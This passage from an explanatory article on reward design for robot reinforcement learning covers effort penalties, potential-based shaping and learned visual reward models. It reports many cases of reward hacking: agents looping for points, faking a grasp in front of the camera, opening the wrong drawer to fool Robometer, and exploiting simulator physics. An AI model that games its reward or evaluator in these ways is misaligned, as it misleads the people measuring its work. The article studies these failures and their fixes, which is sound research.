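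In practice the margin can be even smaller, because a robot that stands still often earns part of the speed reward. Under Sabatini and colleagues' formula, a stationary robot earns about 2% of the maximum when the command is 1 metre per second, and exp(−1), or 37%, when it is 0.5 metres per second. If the reward of 0.5 in the example were the full reward for matching the slower command, standing still would earn 0.18 per step, more than walking would earn even before the designer doubled the penalty.

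Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with a small open-source robot. They observed that the agent might ignore the reward for following commands and learn to stand still, since that satisfied several penalties at once. Their remedy was to phase the penalties in:

total reward = velocity reward − k × penalties

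The factor k starts at 0 and rises slowly to 1, so the robot first learns to follow commands in any way and then refines its movement. Without this schedule, the robots kept the penalties low but followed the commands poorly.

Phasing in the penalty helps a robot that would otherwise settle for standing still before it had discovered an efficient gait, but it doesn't help if the final weights give every gait a negative net reward. In the example with the doubled penalty, walking has a negative net reward once k passes 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and further training would then favour standing still unless the robot had found a gait with a lower penalty.

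### When ending the episode early pays best

Simulators usually end an attempt when the robot falls, after which it receives no more rewards or penalties. If penalties would outweigh rewards however the robot continued, it gets the highest total reward by falling as soon as it can.

A torque penalty can create this situation because a robot's motors must work to keep it standing. Suppose that, with the doubled penalty, the robot loses 0.1 reward per step while standing. It can instead fall over within ten steps, losing 0.5 per step as it falls. The table gives the undiscounted totals for an attempt of up to 1,000 steps and shows how three common fixes change them.

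| Behaviour | No repair | Bonus of 0.2 per step for staying up | Penalty of 200 for falling | Each step's reward clipped at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk for 1,000 steps | −300 | −100 | −300 | 0 |
| Stand for 1,000 steps | −100 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Fall after 10 steps | −5 | −3 | −205 | 0 |

A survival bonus rewards the robot for staying up, but it adds the same amount to walking and standing, so it cannot make the robot walk. Fu, Kumar and colleagues set theirs at 20 times the target speed and subtract 20 times the gap between the actual and target speeds. At a target of 0.9 metres per second, a stationary robot gains 18 and loses 18, and it has no energy penalty because its joints don't move. A robot walking at exactly the target speed keeps the 18, minus a penalty for the energy it uses. In training, their robot first learned to stand still and only later began to move forward.

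A penalty for falling works if it exceeds what the robot would lose by staying up. In the example, any penalty above 95 makes standing better than falling. Sabatini and colleagues use a weight of −200 for both humanoids.

Clipping sets any negative reward to zero, which removes the robot's reason to fall. Kim, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control*, do this for the two-legged robot Cassie, whose reward includes a torque penalty. They clip the reward because, they say, large penalties destabilize learning. But all three behaviours in the table then score the same, so the reward gives the robot no direction in which to improve. Clipping can also cancel the penalty on effort. In Kim and colleagues' reward, the positive terms add up to at most 1.5 per step, and placing a foot on an edge subtracts 1.5. Once a foot is on an edge,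 the total is already zero and extra torque doesn't lower it. Clipping is still used, and one of the comparison methods in Xing and colleagues' paper clips its task reward at zero.

### Rewarding position only at the end

A reward for matching a speed at every step forces the robot to pay for effort at every step too. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, instead gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a target position and six seconds to reach it. The task reward applies only during the last second and is proportional to

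1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. A robot that stays 5 metres away earns about 4% of the maximum. Penalties on torque, joint acceleration, changes of command, collisions and foot acceleration apply throughout.

A robot rewarded for reaching a position can choose its own path, speed and gait, and can slow down where moving takes more effort. To cross a gap, for instance, it needs to leap forward and then slow down on landing, which a reward for constant speed discourages. Rudin and colleagues compared three policies trained with the same penalties and measured the hardest terrain that each could cross at least 95% of the time. The policy trained to match a speed crossed gaps of 0.15 metres and climbed stairs with steps 0.22 metres high. The policy rewarded for position throughout the episode managed 0.65-metre gaps and 0.20-metre steps, and the one rewarded for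 position only at the end managed 1.2-metre gaps and 0.40-metre steps. The real robot jumped a 0.6-metre gap.

Rudin and colleagues argue that minimizing the penalties no longer counteracts the task reward. This is true unless the penalties on even the least-penalized route add up to more than the reward for arriving, in which case the robot again gets a higher total reward by standing still.

The delayed reward also had side effects. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away counts for only 13% of its full value, so the robot waited and then sprinted at the last moment. To discourage this, Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for every step on which the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. When the reward period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target just before time ran out, which would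 have made a real robot crash. A longer period forced it to stop in a stable position.

Early in training, the robot rarely reached the target, so Rudin and colleagues temporarily rewarded any movement towards it. They removed this bonus once the task reward reached half its maximum (permanent rewards for progress can reinforce going round in loops). A different random seed could still ruin a training run.

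### Gaits from an energy penalty

Besides preventing damage, effort penalties can help produce a gait. Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained the A1 with only three reward terms, one for speed and direction, one for energy and one for survival, and gave it no example to copy. They trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds. At the lowest speed the robot walked, at the middle speed it trotted, moving diagonally opposite legs together, and at the highest it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The same gaits appeared on the real robot.

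They compared the energy used in simulation with that of a model-predictive controller that followed a preset gait and did not directly minimize energy.

| Target speed | Gait | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The learned policy used 65% less energy for walking and 47% less for trotting, but only 3% less for bouncing. When Fu, Kumar and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy tapped its feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors. The vibration in Xing and colleagues' Go2 suggests that rewarding speed alone still causes this problem.

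However, the energy term did not produce the gaits on its own. All ten training runs on perfectly flat ground ended in tilted, unstable gaits, and the robot learned good gaits only on slightly uneven ground. A single policy trained on randomly chosen speeds learned to walk and trot but not to bounce. Fu, Kumar and colleagues obtained all three gaits in one policy by first having it imitate the three separate policies.

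The formula used to measure effort also affects which behaviour is penalised. Under the torque-times-speed formula, a motor holding a heavy load motionless incurs no penalty, like the motor pushing against the jammed drawer, although a real motor heats up while doing so. When the load drives the motor backwards, the penalty becomes negative, so the agent gets a small reward for braking. Aractingi and colleagues use a more realistic measure for the Solo12 robot, which adds friction losses to the heat produced in the motor coils. This heat grows with the square of the torque, so standing on bent legs uses energy. As they raised the weight on this penalty from 0 to 10, the robot's body height rose from 23 to 25 centimetres, consistent with straighter legs.

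Aractingi and colleagues then compared this power penalty with the more common combination of penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. In simulation, with a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot trained with the combination used an average of 15.5 watts and had a speed error of 0.122 metres per second. With a power penalty weighted at 2, it used 12.0 watts and had almost the same error, 0.121. With no power penalty, it used 17.7 watts and had an error of 0.079, so the penalty reduced power use but made the robot follow the commanded speed less accurately. The comparison included only one setting of the three conventional weights, and other settings might do better. They also found the single weight easier to tune, because it replaces three terms with different units.

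### Why policies switch between extreme commands

Without a penalty on actions, trained policies often switch between full power in one direction and full power in the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. This can be the best solution to a simulated task, but it wears out the hardware on a real robot.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain it with a result from optimal control theory. Suppose a motor command *a* ranges from −1 to 1 and enters the equations of motion linearly. Its effect on future reward at any moment is then *b* × *a*, where *b* depends on the situation. The best command maximizes *b* × *a* minus the action cost.

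| Action cost | Best command | b = 0.6 | b = 1.4 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full power in the direction of b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value of a | Zero if b is between −1 and 1, otherwise full power | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Square of a | b / 2, up to the limit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

An absolute-value penalty therefore leads to a policy that switches between full power and no power. A squared penalty allows intermediate commands, but when b is large enough the best command is still full power. Making the penalty ten times smaller has the same effect on the best command as making b ten times larger, so a weak squared penalty may change very little.

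Seyde and colleagues tested this on standard simulated tasks with four training algorithms. Policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum command for each motor generally performed about as well as the usual policies, which could also choose any command in between. On several tasks, the usual policies mostly chose the extremes anyway. On a task with a penalty on actions, in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it, the policy used full power for the swing and commands near zero for balancing. This matches the table's prediction if b is large during the swing and small afterward.

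Stronger penalties also have drawbacks. When Seyde and colleagues penalized both the size of commands and the changes between them, a simulated four-legged robot moved more smoothly, but it resisted disturbances only slightly better and scored lower on the original reward. On tasks with sparse rewards, which an agent must explore to find, action penalties stopped the usual policies from learning. These policies reduced their effort and ended with a return of zero, which is the standing-still problem again. Policies restricted to full power solved the same tasks because they could not reduce their effort.

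Designers can also limit extreme commands without changing the reward. Sabatini and colleagues used SAC, a training algorithm whose early random commands cluster near the limits if the permitted range is much too wide. They set the range from the robot's joint limits and started with small variations around its normal stance. Even with these measures and all the usual penalties, the Unitree G1 humanoid sometimes earned high reward without moving naturally.

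### Why rewards on actions are tied to one body

Designers usually have to change the effort weights when they move a reward to another robot. Sabatini and colleagues use a torque weight of 0.00001 for the ANYmal robots and 0.0002, 20 times as large, for the lighter four-legged Unitree robots. The weight on matching the commanded velocity varies only between 1 and 1.5. If twelve ANYmal motors each exerted 40 newton-metres, the penalty per step would be 0.19 with the ANYmal weight but 3.84 with the Unitree weight, far more than the reward the robot could receive for walking.

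Learned rewards have a deeper problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert and infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

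r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same best policy as r. The extra terms pay the agent for reaching states with a higher Φ. If the learned reward sees only the state and the command, it must build in a prediction of where each command leads, and that prediction can fail on another body.

If a cart's charger is at the right-hand end of a track, a learned reward might give +1 for the command "right", because that command always brought the expert closer to the charger. If someone then reverses the motor's wiring, the same command drives the cart away from the charger but still earns +1 at every step. A reward for being at the charger would still work.

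Fu, Luo and Levine call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered, where dynamics are the rules by which actions change the state. They prove that if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned reward produces the best policy in the training environment, then the learned reward equals the true reward up to a constant and works under any dynamics. The theorem also assumes that chains of links connect all the states in the training environment, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

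Their second theorem is the converse, that a reward which still works after any change of dynamics must depend on the state alone. This is true of rewards based on the state and the command. If two commands have exactly the same effect on a body, the true reward gives no reason to prefer either, so a learned reward that is higher for one of them leads to a different policy. But the theorem as stated is too broad for rewards that also depend on the next state. The Φ terms above leave the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, provided that the program calculates them from the state the robot actually reaches. A reward for the command itself, apart from its effect, does not transfer.

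Fu, Luo and Levine tested their method, AIRL, by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In the first test, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze, where the opening in the wall moved from the left side to the right between the two environments. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents whose reward included actions tried to follow the old path, which was blocked. GAN-GCL, an earlier method of learning rewards, scored −40.2 with actions in the reward and −41.8 without them, while a policy copied directly from the first maze scored −29.9.

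In the second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward. The copied policy scored −58.8, and AIRL with a state-action reward also failed to move the ant forward. GAN-GCL failed whether its reward included actions (−44.8) or not (−43.4), so leaving out actions doesn't help if the method learns a poor reward.

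Leaving actions out of the reward can be a disadvantage if the robot's body stays the same. When Fu, Luo and Levine used AIRL only to imitate an expert on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) later relaxed the state-only condition in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They let the learned reward depend on actions but removed information about where those actions lead. Their method, DARL, compresses the state and the action separately and trains the compressed versions to contain as little information as possible about the next state. It also averages reward models saved throughout training, because the final model had become poor at judging unskilled behaviour.

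Luo and colleagues tested DARL on four simulated robots under varying gravity. They measured how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether a training update had improved the policy. The two agreed 91 to 94% of the time with DARL, compared with 29 to 61% for state-only AIRL and 24 to 53% for AIRL with actions. One of the robots, the Ant, has a torque penalty in its standard reward, which violates AIRL's assumption that the true reward depends only on the state. Changing gravity is a different test from disabling two legs because it leaves the robot's limbs and motors intact. DARL was sensitive to how strongly it removed information about the next state. Removing too little left the reward tied to the old dynamics, while removing too much discarded information needed to judge the behaviour.

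## Robots: rewarding measured results

A reward for an open drawer works for any robot that can open one, so the designer doesn't have to retune it for every set of motors. But a robot can undo and repeat some results to collect more reward, and the training program often has to judge from a camera image whether the drawer is open.

### Rewarding progress without charging for retreat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so they added a shaping reward (an extra reward that guides learning) whenever the bicycle got closer, but did not penalize the agent for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

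OpenAI researchers saw a similar loop in 2016 in *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and turned in a large circle, timed to hit each target as it came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

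The bicycle undoes its own progress by riding away, whereas the game restores the boat's targets, much as the StarCraft units restored their own shields. In each case, the agent is rewarded for every gain and not penalized for any loss. The layout of the course also matters. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon.

### A shaping reward that cancels around a loop

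Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards of the wrong form. Their safe form starts with a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. (These are the same terms that prevent a program from inferring a unique reward by watching an expert.) Over T moves, the discounted extras add up to

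(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the starting and final potentials remain. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the discounted final potential shrinks toward zero as the attempt goes on. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gets the same total from shaping, and the best policy under the ordinary reward stays the best. If attempts can end, the designer should also set the potential to zero at the end, or the agent will be rewarded for where it stops.

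Suppose the bicycle starts 20 metres from the goal and each move changes the distance by 2 metres. One reward gives 1 point for every metre the bicycle moves closer and no penalty for moving away. The other uses minus the distance as its potential, with no discounting for now.

| Move around the circle | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m to 18 m | +2 | +2 |
| 18 m to 16 m | +2 | +2 |
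| 16 m to 18 m | 0 | −2 |
| 18 m to 20 m | 0 | −2 |
| Whole circle | +4 | 0 |

With a discount rate of 0.99, circling forever under the progress-only reward is worth about 101, while riding straight to the goal is worth about 19. A bonus for arriving would have to exceed about 90 to make riding straight the better choice. Under the potential-based reward, circling and riding straight are both worth exactly 20, so even a small bonus for arriving makes riding straight better.

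*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Except for multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, any other change may make an inferior policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another way to see why potentials are harmless. Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return that will follow. An agent that starts with the potentials built into its Q-values makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess, which experience can correct, about which states are promising.

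The guarantee covers only the reward that the designer adds. If the ordinary reward is the *CoastRunners* score, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for that score, so the boat keeps circling. To stop the circling, the designer would have to change the score itself, for example by subtracting points when a target reappears and adding a reward for finishing.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee and can change the best policy. These rewards can work if the designer watches for loops, or removes the bonus once the robot has learned the task, as Rudin and colleagues did with ANYmal.

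### A hand in front of the camera

A simulator can calculate the bicycle's exact distance from its goal. Outside a simulator, the reward usually depends on a sensor reading, which the robot may be able to fake.

In 2017, OpenAI described an agent trained with a reward that a program inferred from human choices. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the one that came closer to the goal. In one task, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object. The evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint, so the robot appeared to be holding the object.

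OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The evaluators could then tell a real grasp from a fake one, although neither they nor the task had changed.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Engineers increasingly replace the human evaluator with a visual reward model, a neural network that produces a score from an instruction and camera frames. Such a model can misjudge even what the camera shows clearly. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a robot trains on those scores.

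In their first task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails at the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the researchers count it as a wrong-object failure. The simulator tracks the position of every drawer, so they can measure these failures without using the reward model.

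The experiment used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into short sequences of arm movements. It initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run gave it 5,040 more attempts. In some runs, the reward was the probability of success that Robometer, a reward model, estimated from eight frames. In others, it was the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer has opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy.

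| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer, the policy came to open the wrong drawer almost as often as it completed the task, but a developer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer was working. All five Robometer runs showed the wrong-drawer effect. The 1.6-point increase under the true signal is well within the margin of error of ±3.6 points.

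The published training method penalizes the robot for each step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress to the reward, and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of attempts, the probability exceeded that threshold in 89% of failures involving the wrong object but only 73% of real successes. A robot trained this way could stop incurring step penalties sooner by opening the wrong drawer.

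Luo, Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment from a second starting policy, which had already trained on learned rewards. This time they gave the true reward after each decision, as the change in a potential that rises from 0 when the drawer is closed to 1 when it is open 54 millimetres. Before discounting, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so pulling the drawer back and forth gains nothing. This reward raised success by 13.3 points and barely changed wrong-object failures (−1.6 points), whereas Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8.

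### Why an accurate reward model missed it

Developers often test a reward model by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Robometer achieved 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, which looks respectable. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts in which the robot did little of anything, and those are easy to recognise. On the other 72, the wrong-object failures, Robometer did barely better than guessing:

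(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

The easy failures make up 83% of the average and hide the poor result on the rest.

Luo, Xu and colleagues also changed the instruction but kept the same frames. With "pick up the cup", the scores for drawer-opening attempts fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", the average score for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, while the score for those that had opened the top drawer stayed near 0.6. Robometer's scores therefore depend on the kind of task, but apparently not much on which drawer the instruction names. Extra depth cues, which solved the problem with the simulated hand, would probably not help here, because the frames already show which drawer is open.

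### How training reweights behaviour

To explain why success and failure rise together, Luo, Xu and colleagues use a known result about policies that incur a penalty for drifting from their starting point. Such a policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Suppose behaviour i had probability qᵢ at the start, has probability pᵢ now and earns reward rᵢ. At the best mixture, shifting a little probability from one behaviour to another gains nothing, so rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) must be the same for every behaviour. Rearranging gives

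pᵢ ∝ qᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β)

The best policy multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β reduces the penalty for drifting from the old probabilities, so the best policy favours high scores more strongly.

In the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. In the next table, each attempt gets its group's average score. The last column uses a true signal, which is 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

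| Outcome | Share at the start | Robometer, β = 0.5 | Robometer, β = 0.1 | True signal, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 29.7% | 60.7% | 60.5% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 22.9% | 36.8% | 6.7% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 47.4% | 2.4% | 32.8% |

For the wrong drawer at β = 0.5, the calculation is 0.141 × exp(0.61/0.5) = 0.476. Dividing by the total for all three outcomes, 2.080, gives 22.9%. This outcome becomes more common even though Robometer scores it lower than success, because it takes share from the much larger group of failures that score 0.18.

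When the penalty on drifting is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for everything it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scores 0.61, compared with an overall average of 0.32, so it should become more common, and it did.

If the wrong outcome scores higher than success, hard training eventually replaces success as well. For the second starting policy, wrong-object failures scored 0.70 on average and successes 0.63. By the formula, training multiplies the ratio of these failures to successes by exp(0.07/β), about 2 at β = 0.1 but about 33 at β = 0.02. Luo, Xu and colleagues saw this in a simpler experiment, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 while wrong-object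 failures rose from 14 to 53.

The formula only roughly predicts the results of full training, because it redistributes behaviour that the starting policy already shows, whereas retraining the whole network can create new behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues reweighted the individual scores of the first starting policy's attempts and predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points under Robometer. The actual rise averaged 10.2 points over eight runs. For some other rewards, the formula overestimated the gain in success by a wide margin.

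### Predicting the failure before training

The rule needs only attempts by the untrained policy, so Luo, Xu and colleagues could test it in advance on a second task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the target was stacking the decoy, and those were the two outcomes to compare.

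Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. When a decoy of nearly the same red was in that position, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. The researchers predicted that this would cause problems, and training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. Training with the simulator's own success signal instead eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, training with Robometer reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to none. It produced the same reduction in a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys, as the researchers had predicted.

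The same reward model can thus be harmless or ruinous depending on what the starting policy tends to do. A general accuracy test can't reveal this because it doesn't cover that policy's own failures. Luo, Xu and colleagues propose a check that does, but it requires someone to label which of 120 to 512 attempts acted on the wrong object. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies with full training, and in seven they made the prediction beforehand.

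### Putting the other drawers back

Their fix removes any score the robot gets for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state, returns the other drawers to their starting positions, and re-renders the camera frames for Robometer to score. In a causal diagram, this removes the path from the upper drawer to the reward.

On the starting policy's attempts, the average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successful attempts still scored 0.61. Training on the re-rendered frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same changes as training on the true signal produced. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

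Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the reset matters. A blunter rule gave no reward if any other object moved more than a millimetre. On the drawers, the robot had moved another drawer that far in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. Training under this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Luo, Xu and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row covers 120 trials.

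| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the completion signal is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The three trained policies' success rates are too close to rank. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that wrong-object failures carry over to hardware, but they don't test training on real images. Robometer's scores on the real videos suggest that training on real images would lead to the same failures. ItsScores for the untrained policy averaged 0.59 on wrong-object failures, against 0.10 across all trials.

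Re-rendering requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, and such a simulator can often measure success directly. Re-rendering saves the designer from writing a separate success test for each task, but it doesn't work on ordinary video from a real robot. It also hides side effects. A robot that pulled the upper drawer off its rails while opening the middle one would not be penalized, because the program puts the upper drawer back before scoring.

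### Perceived and true success

A reward model can also fail to recognise success. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) built SOLE-R1, a model that takes video of a robot, generates written reasoning at each step and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. The estimate, clipped and rescaled, is the robot's only reward. They tested SOLE-R1 on 40 manipulation tasks, in four simulators and on a real robot. The robot started each task with random movements and had no demonstrations to learn from.

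For each task, they compared perceived success, the highest progress the reward model reported, with true success, the highest reward from an accurate signal that the robot never received. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the reward model has correctly rated the robot's progress as low but hasn't given it a useful signal for improving.

Robots trained with SOLE-R1 as the reward model succeeded at least half the time on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are general-purpose models from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Schroeder and colleagues also watched recordings of failures and assigned each one a main cause. Failures with GPT-5 and Gemini came mostly from reward hacking, while those with SOLE-R1 came more often from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn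 from.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Mistook a goal-like appearance for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% |

They reviewed only 100 attempts across all the methods, so the smaller differences mean little. The large difference in the first row fits the behaviour of the trained robots, which learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that GPT-5 or Gemini would report success. For instance, these models sometimes reported that the robot had lifted an object when the object had only disappeared behind the gripper, the same mistake OpenAI's human evaluators had made.

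Because SOLE-R1 is cautious about giving reward, it may miss the moment when a gripper first touches a handle, and the robot then gets no reward for a step it needs to learn. This is the easier failure for a developer to deal with, though, because a robot that earns little reward is visibly not learning.

Much of SOLE-R1's resistance to reward hacking came from examples of failure. Schroeder and colleagues inserted random movements into expert demonstrations, so the training videos included missed grasps and recoveries. Without those examples, the model began to reward a gripper for hovering near an object, and reward hacking increased substantially. Luo, Xu and colleagues similarly recommend training reward models on videos of the right action applied to the wrong object. They didn't test SOLE-R1 on their drawers. SOLE-R1 could distinguish correct from incorrect grasps in recordings of another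 policy, but Robometer's results show that such a test may predict little about what happens in training.

Newer judges are more accurate on average. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge, released in October, whose training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction. Its accuracy, averaged equally over successes and failures, was 95.2% on attempts by a robot model that appeared in some of its training videos, and 78.2% on videos from laboratories and robots outside its robot-specific training. Chen didn't use the judge as a reward, and its average accuracy can hide a group of high-scoring failures, as Robometer's did.

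### When the reading is correct

One way to check whether the measurement is at fault is to retrain with the true state instead of the measured one. When the drawer experiment did this, the rise in wrong-object failures almost disappeared. Using the true state would also stop the robot hand from earning reward for a fake grasp. It would not change what the bicycle or the boat did, because the simulator already had the bicycle's exact position and the game counted every target correctly.

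Measurement can fail even without a camera. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played *NetHack*, a dungeon game, and had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It appeared to succeed in 40% of attempts, but it had stayed on the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. The agent collected the reward when a monster beside it happened to look like the Oracle. The reward function checked the displayed symbol, although the game also stored the monster's true identity.

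An accurate measurement doesn't help if the designer has left something out of the target. The completion signal in the drawer task measured only the middle drawer, so a robot could open the upper drawer as well and still earn full reward. Across eight runs with this signal, success rose by 14.5 points, but 3.7 of those points came from attempts in which the robot also pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. Luo, Xu and colleagues count these attempts as successes, though an owner who wanted the other drawers left alone might not.

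Sometimes the reading and the target are both sound, but the simulator allows something that the real world doesn't. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, with rewards for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. At first the playing field had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the field, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it out through the wall, which left the seekers with nothing to climb. The seekers learned to stand on a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The reward correctly reflected who was hidden, so a better sensor wouldn't have helped, and the researchers had to repair the simulated world.

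Learned simulators have similar gaps. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game *Doom*. The agent found ways to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing and even extinguished fireballs as they formed. These movements scored well in the simulation but would have failed in the real game.

An unexpected solution is sometimes a discovery rather than a fault. Batra and colleagues (2024) wanted a simulated humanoid to find as many gaits as possible, and classified each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a value of zero was impossible. When they removed the rule that ended an attempt if the torso dropped too low, the robot fell over and moved along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The measurement had correctly recorded a gait that the researchers thought couldn't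 exist. This was a useful result for a project looking for unusual gaits, but a designer who wanted an upright walk would have needed to keep the torso rule.

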